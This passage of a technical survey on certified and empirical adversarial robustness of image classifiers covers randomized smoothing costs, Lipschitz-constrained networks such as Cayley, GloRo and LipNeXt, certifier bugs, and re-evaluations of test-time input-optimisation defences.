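### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Salman and colleagues also ran SmoothAdv as an attack on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 steps of PGD. With one noise draw per gradient, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network. More draws made it stronger and narrowed the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, but going beyond 128 brought no noticeable gain. Evaluating with too few draws will therefore make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is.

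The certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv networks was higher than the attacked accuracy of the networks trained only with noise. The true robust accuracy of the noise-trained networks therefore lies roughly between their own certified accuracy and that of SmoothAdv. For the best network at each radius, this range is 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% to 38% at 1.0. The certificates of the noise-trained networks thus understate their robust accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points.

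The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained transformer keeps 86% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the fine-tuned diffusion denoiser has 65.5% certified accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the transformer's true robust accuracy is at most 20.5 points higher than the denoiser's.

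### The cost of sampling

Each noisy copy needs a pass through the network. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, with 65% accuracy and abstentions on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, accuracy rose to 69%, and abstentions fell to 1%.

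Denoisers increase computation time. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies of an image take about two minutes, and certifying the full test set would take one GPU two weeks. Lei and colleagues found that DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and votes for each copy, took 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image with only 10,000 copies.

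Predicting the certified radius instead of computing it from samples would be faster, but would lose the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict certified radii and finds that the network overestimates them on 19% to 23% of test images.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires still more sampling. But the number of samples grows slowly as the permitted rate falls. When all votes agree, reducing the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. The need for thousands of passes per image is harder to avoid, and is the main practical reason to prefer a network that needs only one pass to certify an image.

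## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its logits can change as the input changes. If a bound on this constant is known, a single forward pass is enough to certify an image. These certificates hold with certainty, whereas those from smoothing hold with high probability. The classifier also uses no random sampling.

### From the margin to a radius

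Write F(x) for the vector of logits. F is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if, for every pair of inputs,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Suppose the top logit leads the next one by a margin M. A perturbation δ changes the logits by some vector Δ no longer than L‖δ‖, and the lead of class y over class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the lead shrinks most when the top logit falls by ‖Δ‖/√2, its rival rises by ‖Δ‖/√2 and the other logits stay put. The lead then shrinks by √2‖Δ‖, which is at most √2L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

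R = M / (√2 L)

With M = 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.424, just above 108/255 (0.4235), the largest of the three radii that papers usually report on CIFAR-10. The other two are 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282).

The margin M is a poor measure of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is 0.24. Scaling up the logits, as defensive distillation did, does not increase the certified radius, because it multiplies M and L by the same factor.

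### Why the product of the layers is loose

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers bound it layer by layer. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so in a plain network the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on L.

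The product of the layers' spectral norms is a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant only when every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. For example, if one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2 and the bound is 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million.

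Ordinary training does not limit the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so the bound it gives on the whole network can be very loose. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found a product of about ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while the steepest slopes they could find near test images averaged 96. With a bound of ten million, a margin of 10 between the top two class scores certifies an L2 radius below one millionth.

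Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm lowers the network's Lipschitz bound to 1, but it also shrinks the smaller singular values. A layer with singular values of 10 and 1 becomes one with 1 and 0.1, and a signal scaled by 0.1 in ten successive layers shrinks by a factor of ten billion. The network then satisfies the constraint but can't produce useful margins.

### Layers and activations that preserve length

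The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so the matrix preserves the length of every vector. A stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants.

The ReLUs between the layers can still shorten vectors. Given (1, −3), a pair of ReLUs outputs (1, 0), which reduces the length from 3.16 to 1 and blocks the gradient to the second entry. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduced GroupSort, an activation that divides the entries into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and turns (−3, 1) into (1, −3). Sorting only reorders the entries, so its Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) is a permutation matrix, and gradients keep their length during backpropagation. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025)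 cites the combination of orthogonal layers and MaxMin as making the product bound tight.

### Cayley convolutions

Gradient steps on an orthogonal matrix would normally destroy its orthogonality. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, let the optimiser adjust an unconstrained matrix W and compute an orthogonal matrix Q from it:

A = W − Wᵀ and Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

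For a 2 by 2 matrix W, Q depends only on the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of W. If the upper right entry exceeds the lower left by 0.5, Q is a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of A are purely imaginary and so no eigenvalue of I + A is zero.

A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is far too large to invert. The Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, with a row and a column for each channel. The layer works as follows:

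1. Pad the kernel to the size of the image and take the Fourier transform of both.
2. At each frequency, subtract from the kernel's matrix its conjugate transpose, the complex counterpart of Wᵀ.
3. Apply the Cayley formula and multiply the image's channels by the result.
4. Transform back.

Every step is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through the inverse and the subtraction to W, and an ordinary optimiser such as Adam can update W without constraints. In 32-bit arithmetic, the trained layers that should preserve length did so to within one part in 100,000. The inversions take a lot of computation, because a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image needs 1,024 of them, each on a 64 by 64 matrix, at every training step. After training, the user can compute the matrices once and store them.

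Orthogonality fixes L but does not create large margins. Trockman and Kolter therefore trained with a hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε₀ − M), where M is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once the network classifies an image correctly and the prediction is certified at radius ε₀. They set ε₀ to 0.5, although they certified at a smaller radius, 0.141. A larger ε₀ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

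### GloRo: the certificate as an extra class

Leino and colleagues leave the layers unconstrained and put the bound into the loss. Their GloRo networks have one additional output, ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the logit of ⊥ is

z_⊥ = the largest value of z_i + ε K_ij over all i ≠ j

where K_ij bounds how fast the gap between z_j and z_i can change. It is the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last layer. If those rows are orthogonal and have length 1, their difference has length √2, which gives the same √2 as before.

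Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, ε is 0.141 and every K is 5. The logit of ⊥ is then 1.1 + 0.141 × 5 ≈ 1.81, which is below 2.0, so the network predicts the first class and the image is certified. If every K is 8, the logit of ⊥ rises to about 2.23, which is above 2.0, so the network abstains.

Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs, and ⊥ is never the correct answer. The optimiser can reduce the probability of ⊥ by widening the margin or lowering the spectral norms. The gradient of a spectral norm with respect to its matrix is uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that the matrix stretches most and u is the direction in which it sends v. A training step therefore reduces the stretch where it is largest. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the product of the spectral norms from about ten million to 15.8. A search for the network's steepest slope found one of 11.0, so the bound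 was at most 44% too high.

Certification is almost free. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while randomised smoothing took more than ten hours.

### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

The networks discussed so far are small by current standards. *LipNeXt* describes an architecture with up to two billion weights, made possible by removing the computation that turns free parameters into orthogonal matrices. Its weight matrices X start out orthogonal, and the optimiser moves them only to other orthogonal matrices:

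1. Backpropagate as usual to get the gradient G with respect to X.
2. Take the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, which discards any change that would stretch vectors.
3. Use Adam to turn this into a small skew-symmetric step S.
4. Replace X with X exp(S).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Because S is small, I + S + S²/2 is usually an accurate enough approximation of the exponential, and it takes only a few matrix multiplications to compute. But the errors add up, so the training code resets every singular value of X to 1 at the end of each epoch.

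This method works for matrices but not for convolution kernels. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if it shifts the whole image, possibly flipping its sign. The architecture therefore replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of a quarter of the channels, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also replaces MaxMin with an absolute value applied to three quarters of the channels.

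### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two other designs useful for comparison are AOL (2022), which rescales its weights so that the layers become nearly orthogonal during training, and BRONet (2025), which builds orthogonal layers from reflections. The table shows certified accuracy under L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, as reported in *LipNeXt*.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
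|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

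The last row appears to be the best deterministic result so far. Generated images contributed more to this result than model size did. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, while the largest LipNeXt, with over seven times as many weights, added only 1.3 points more. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a case of robust overfitting. More data will not help indefinitely, since Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

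Smoothing still certifies more images at the larger radii. Interpolating between the results for the fine-tuned diffusion denoiser gives a certified accuracy of about 78% at 72/255 and 70% at 108/255, which is 9 and 14 points higher than LipNeXt.

On ImageNet, the usual radius for these networks is also 36/255, far below the L2 budget of 3.0 common in attacks.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
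|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The two-billion-weight network leads the best BRONet by half a point. It has 23 times as many weights but was trained without generated images. At a radius of 1.0, a separately trained version has 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design with 51 million weights. This is a large gain for this family, but the first noise-trained smoothing networks had 29% certified accuracy at the larger radius of 1.5.

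On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it. The one-billion-weight LipNeXt also trains slightly faster per epoch than BRONet on the same kind of machine, partly because it can use 16-bit arithmetic.

### The same networks under attack

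Few papers attack the networks they certify. The table gives L2 results from two that do. RKO is a constraint that takes less computation and orthogonalises a flattened version of the kernel. This keeps the convolution's spectral norm at or below 1, but the convolution does not preserve the length of its input.

| Network | Dataset and radius | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
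| Cayley | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 75.3% | 67.7% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| RKO | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 74.5% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| GloRo | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | Not tested | 58.4% |
| GloRo | MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | Not tested | 95.7% |
| GloRo | MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | Not tested | 62.8% |

The Cayley network's true robust accuracy lies between 59.2% and 65.1%. Trockman and Kolter used only AutoAttack's two PGD variants, but found that decision-based attacks did not lower the accuracy further, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

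Much of the gap between attacked and certified accuracy probably comes from the certificate, which assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest possible rate all the way to the edge of the ball. Around the Cayley network's test images, a search for the steepest slope found 0.74, whereas the certificate assumes 1. If 0.74 were the true limit near an image, its certified radius would be 35% larger. For the GloRo network, Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the bound of 15.8 with the 11.0 they found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. The looseness of that bound therefore explains at most about half of the 11-point gap to PGD. The slope near a typical test image was only 3.7, so a bound computed separately for each image could close more of the gap, but would take more computation.

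RKO has higher accuracy than Cayley under attack but lower certified accuracy. Certified accuracy depends partly on how tight each network's bound is, so it can rank networks differently from their actual robustness.

### Lost expressiveness and clean accuracy

Critics object that the constraint makes networks too rigid. *LiST* argues that it often prevents them from producing the large margins that certification needs. Clean accuracies support the objection. LipNeXt reaches 92.7% on CIFAR-10, about four points below the best adversarially trained transformer, and 57.0% on ImageNet, 26 points below the classifier with a diffusion denoiser.

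Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant L does not by itself rule out any labelling, because dividing the logits by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any label. The division does shrink the margins, so the bound is restrictive only when large margins are also required. Any robust classifier has to meet that requirement in some form.

Specific architectures could still be too weak to represent the right function. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that networks with GroupSort can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues note, however, that the proof uses L-infinity geometry and does not carry over directly to L2. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for residual networks, including some with ReLUs. Both results cover functions with a single output, and the case of many logits is open.

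Leino and colleagues prove that if a network is robust at radius ε on every image in a finite set, then a classifier exists that a single global Lipschitz bound certifies at that radius on all of them. Any two images in the set with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. A function that grows with distance from a boundary midway between them can therefore certify every image with the same slope everywhere, so the classifier doesn't need to be steeper in some places than in others. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier or that it will be accurate on new images.

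The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the target radius. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for 1.0. The choice of architecture is also limited. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

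### When the spectral norm is too low

The radius is inversely proportional to L, so an estimate of L that is too low makes the certificate false. The usual estimator, the power method, can only err in that direction. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the result approaches the true value from below. If the initial v is orthogonal to the direction M stretches most, the method may never find that direction.

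Gram iteration approaches from above. It replaces the matrix itself with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After n rounds, the 2ⁿ-th root of that number is an upper bound. For a matrix that doubles the first entry and leaves the second alone, with the power method starting at v = (0.1, 1):

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
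|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.000 |

If this matrix were the whole network and the margin were 0.6, stopping the power method after one iteration would give a radius of 0.36 instead of the correct 0.21.

Small errors in the layers' Lipschitz constants compound across the network. If each of 41 layers has a true constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's constant can be as high as 1.5. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) corrects its certificates for this error because its convolutions are only approximately orthogonal. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose certificates depend on how well low-precision training keeps the matrices orthogonal.

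Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that implementation bugs can invalidate robustness certificates. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but it triggered a bug in the normalisation step of GloRo's power method, which then returned tiny Lipschitz constants. The code calculated a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set. A second bug caused the code to certify any image whose logits were all equal, at every radius, and gradient descent could find such images.

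They then wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved the code correct with a program verifier. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images as stable, compared with 95.76% for the original code, so using sound bounds barely reduced certified accuracy there. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10, it took hours to compute the bounds, and the network it certified had only 57.7% clean accuracy.

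## Moving the input by gradient steps before classifying it

Lipschitz networks need special layers or training. Some defences instead leave a trained classifier unchanged and move each image by a few gradient steps before classifying it, much as an attacker would but with a different goal. The protection depends on what the steps optimise and whether they come before or after the attacker's steps.

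### The anti-adversary layer

An attacker moves an image so that the network becomes less confident in the correct class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed moving it the other way. Their layer sits in front of a classifier f:

1. Run f on the image x and record the predicted class.
2. Starting from γ = 0, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at x + γ, using the predicted class as the label.
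3. Change every entry of γ by α in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ has had K updates, then classify x + γ.

The usual settings were K = 2 and α = 0.15, which can move an entry by 0.3. If every entry of a CIFAR-10 image moves that far, the change has an L2 norm of 16.6, more than thirty times the usual attack budget of 0.5.

Alfarra and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the layer raised the accuracy of five adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack by about 19 points on average. The strongest network's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They label none of their results as L2, so any conclusion about L2 has to be inferred from how the layer works.

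### The same step on a linear classifier

Take the linear classifier used earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, at the point (0.6, 0.8), where the boundary is 0.6 away. An L2 version of the layer moves the image a distance η along w if the score is positive and against w if it is negative. The score therefore becomes

f(x) + η‖w‖ if f(x) > 0, and f(x) − η‖w‖ if f(x) < 0

and its sign never changes. With η = 0.2, the layer shifts the score by 1. The table follows an attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary.

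| Distance moved | Score without layer | Score with layer | Loss without layer | Loss with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.61 | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 0.97 | 1.70 |

The label flips at a distance of 0.6 with or without the layer. Beyond that distance, the layer makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. The layer changes only the loss, which is now flatter on the correct side of the boundary and jumps at the boundary.

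Larger steps in more dimensions flatten the loss much further. If w had the same length but 3,072 entries of equal magnitude, two signed steps of 0.15 would raise the score by 83. That increase is large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Attacks that query the network's probabilities are also less effective, because small changes to the image barely change those probabilities.

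The attacker can avoid the problem by attacking f without the layer. If f misclassifies x + δ, the layer's gradient steps target that wrong class and move the image further into it. The attack transfers more reliably than attacks between two networks normally do, because the defended and undefended classifiers have essentially the same boundary.

On a deep network, a long step can occasionally move the input into a different class. One CIFAR-100 network lost a percentage point of clean accuracy this way. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) described such changes as rare and found that they disappear with smaller steps.

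Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations that fool f also fool the defended classifier, and infer that the robust accuracy of f is a lower bound on the defended classifier's. Their premise implies an upper bound instead, because every adversarial example for f is also one for the defended classifier. If the layer never changes a label, the two accuracies are equal.

Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They prove that an attacker using gradient ascent on the loss needs more steps against the defended classifier, and makes no progress if the layer's step is at least as long as the attacker's. But the proof adds the layer's step to the attacker's copy of the image. In practice, the layer changes the image only for a single classification, and the attacker continues from the image without that change.

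They also argue that worst-case attacks may matter little in practice, because many online services hide their models' weights. The layer might slow an attacker who relies on a service's probabilities, but it does nothing against one who uses only the predicted labels. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries at the same L-infinity budget and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network lowered both figures to 63.7%.

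### Hedge defence

A layer that does not move the input toward the predicted class could in principle move an attacked image back across the decision boundary. Wu, Pan and colleagues noticed in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) that random noise sometimes does this. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the minimum-norm attack FAB reduced accuracy to 0.04% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but adding noise to the attacked images raised it to 84.4%. FAB stops just past the boundary, so a small change is often enough to reverse its effect. PGD moves images further past the boundary, and accuracy under PGD was zero with or without noise.

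Their hedge defence looks for a better perturbation than noise. From a random start near the received image, it takes 20 gradient steps to maximise the cross-entropy loss summed over all C classes:

−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_C

Wu and colleagues expected adversarial training to make the true class's loss less sensitive to gradient steps on the input than the other classes' losses. They therefore expected that attacking every class at once would mostly raise the losses of the false classes.

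The derivative of this sum with respect to the logit z_j is C p_j − 1. The steps therefore tend to raise the logits of classes with a probability above 1/C and lower the rest. Suppose an attack on a ten-class network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.5 and the true class 0.4, and splits the rest equally among the other eight. The weights are then 4 for the wrong class, 3 for the true class and −0.875 for each of the others. The true class can still overtake the wrong one if its logit rises faster along the combined direction, so the argument against the anti-adversary layer does not apply directly.

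With only two classes, the weights are 2p₁ − 1 and 1 − 2p₁, which always favour the current prediction. In Wu and colleagues' two-class linear example, the step repairs the attacked images, but the example sums raw scores instead of cross-entropies. With the loss in their algorithm, the gradient at those images would point in the opposite direction.

Hedge defence has been tested under L2 attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. An image counts as robust only if it was still classified correctly under every attack tried.

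| Adversarially trained network | No defence | Random noise | Hedge defence | Change in clean accuracy with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With perturbed weights | 73.7% | 74.1% | 75.9% | −1.0 points |
| With early stopping | 67.7% | 68.1% | 72.7% | −1.6 points |
| With margin maximisation | 66.1% | 66.2% | 69.8% | −1.2 points |

The attacks behind these figures targeted the network without hedge defence. Wu and colleagues also tried attacks that took the defence into account, using L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. One added a single defensive step after each attack step, which weakened the attack and raised accuracy above 80%. Another attacked the defence and the network together, and lowered accuracy only from 66.4% to 65.8%. The undefended network had 63.2% accuracy under PGD.

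Croce and colleagues found a stronger one. They shortened the defence to five steps while computing the attack, and combined BPDA with EOT over four random starts. They then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defence, again at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Accuracy without defence | With hedge, attack made on the undefended network | With hedge, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|
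| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The apparent gains under L-infinity disappeared. Neither group ran an adaptive L2 attack, so the L2 gains of two to five points have not been tested against one, and they come from the same kind of evaluation that gave misleading results under L-infinity.

### Self-supervised input repair

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) uses an objective without class labels. An attack designed to fool a classifier also disturbs the network's internal representation of the image. The defence measures this disturbance with a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of the same image have similar representations and copies of different images do not. It then searches for a perturbation r that lowers the loss, and classifies the repaired image x + r.

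Because the loss ignores the predicted class, the repair can change a wrong label back to the right one. But an attacker can include the repair in the attack, as Croce and colleagues did with BPDA and EOT, running all 40 repair steps and averaging over 16 random draws. Under this attack, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the network without repair.

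Part of the original overestimate arose because the AutoAttack software returns the clean image when an attack fails. An evaluator who attacks a robust network and passes the results to the defended version is therefore mostly testing that version on clean images. Repair scored 67.0% on AutoAttack's output. When Croce and colleagues instead passed on the highest-loss image found for each input, the score fell to 63.9%, before they had adapted the attack to the defence.

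A related method moves the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. Croce and colleagues attacked this method by averaging the gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes each of them towards a wrong label. The attack reduced accuracy from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Nine defences re-tested

The 2022 study covered nine defences that optimise something at test time. Most change the input, while two adjust the network's activations or compute them by solving an equation. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, with a budget of 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the other defences.

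| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Same network without it | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive repair | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Repair by consistent outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| AID-purifier, which lowers a detector's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
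| ATLD+, one step on a discriminator's score | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SODEF, a differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The study's summary table lists 34.5% as the reported accuracy for closed-loop control. But according to the text, the reported accuracy was 50%, and Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the original test.

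None of the five defences that used an adversarially trained network improved it, and four appeared to weaken it by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Several of these tests used only 1,000 images, so the smaller losses may be noise. Generative purification produced the largest real improvement, but it was applied to a network that had no robustness of its own.

Croce and colleagues tested only SODEF against L2 perturbations. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the underlying network had 59.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. SODEF had 66.8% accuracy when they transferred AutoAttack's output to it, and 58.2% when they transferred the highest-loss images. The L2 gain disappeared in the same way as the L-infinity gains.

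Croce and colleagues still consider test-time optimisation promising. They suggest that a defender's extra computation might force the attacker to use even more, though slower attacks would not by themselves mean that the classifier is robust.

### Later defences that adjust the input

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) reverses the direction of the anti-adversary layer. Its defence moves the image to make the predicted class less likely, and accepts the prediction only if the classifier still predicts that class with high confidence. In the linear example with η = 0.2, an attack that moves the image by 0.7 puts it only 0.1 past the boundary. The test step takes it back across, so the classifier rejects it. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to move the image more than 0.8 instead of 0.6. However, moving it just over 0.4 is enough to make the classifier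 reject it. The paper therefore designs separate adaptive attacks for causing rejections and for getting wrong labels accepted.

Recent work has concentrated on CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduces test-time counterattacks, which change the received image to move its embedding, the vector CLIP computes for it, as far as possible from its starting point. The method measures the L2 distance between embeddings, which is unrelated to an L2 budget for the attacker.

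*Beyond False Stability* (2026) explains that evaluations of these defences commonly run L-infinity PGD on the undefended CLIP model, with an attacker who does not know about the defence. The paper calls this the standard white-box setting, although ignoring the defence is also what inflated the earlier results. *ATAC* (2025) tests its own defence and counterattack defences more strictly, using adaptive attacks built for each. The attacker knows the defence's thresholds, step size and image alterations. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, and proposes choosing the size of the correction separately for each image. None of these results is evidence of robustness to L2 perturbations.

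### Moving the image before the attack

The same step is much more useful if the defender takes it first. For the linear classifier, moving a correctly classified image a distance η along w raises its score by η‖w‖, so its distance to the boundary becomes

(f(x) + η‖w‖) / ‖w‖ = f(x)/‖w‖ + η

With η = 0.2, the point (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.72, 0.96). Its score rises from 3 to 4, and its distance from the boundary rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An attacker who can move the image by 0.7 now fails, but would have succeeded against the anti-adversary layer with the same η.

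*Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) develops this idea for people who upload photographs to a service, where an attacker intercepts a photograph on the way and alters it. The user's software changes the photograph slightly before sending it and discards the original, so the attacker sees only the modified version.

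This threat model assumes that the defender handles the image first, has access to the service's classifier, and can keep the original secret. The defense offers no protection against a user who deliberately uploads an adversarial image. The defender doesn't know the true label and has to use the classifier's prediction instead, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong becomes more firmly misclassified.

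A deep network has no single direction away from every boundary, so Moon and colleagues search for a robust point near the original:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within a distance δ of it.
2. Attack the current image with 20 steps of PGD.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, and move the current image against it.
4. If the current image is now more than δ from the original, bring it back to that distance.
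5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 rounds.

An exact gradient in step 3 would also account for how the attack changes as the image moves. Under L2, that requires dividing second derivatives by the length of the loss gradient, which shrinks towards zero as the image becomes safer. The exact updates became unstable, so Moon and colleagues left out the second derivatives.

They also trained networks for this use by moving each training image to lower its loss, attacking the moved image, and training on the result. The original image can stay close to the decision boundary as long as the gradient steps can reach a robust point, so this method reduces clean accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does.

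### Attackers who try to recover the original

An attacker who doesn't know about the modification treats the received image as the original and looks for an adversarial example within ε of it. An attacker who knows about it has to produce an image within ε of the true original without having seen that original. Moon and colleagues simulated this second attacker by running the modification backwards from the received image and attacking the reconstruction. They tried four attack budgets up to ε and kept the most effective one. The table shows their L2 results under AutoAttack, with δ equal to ε.

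| Dataset and L2 budget | Training | Images modified | Clean | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial | No | 90.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial | Yes | 90.9% | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Pre-emptive | Yes | 92.6% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
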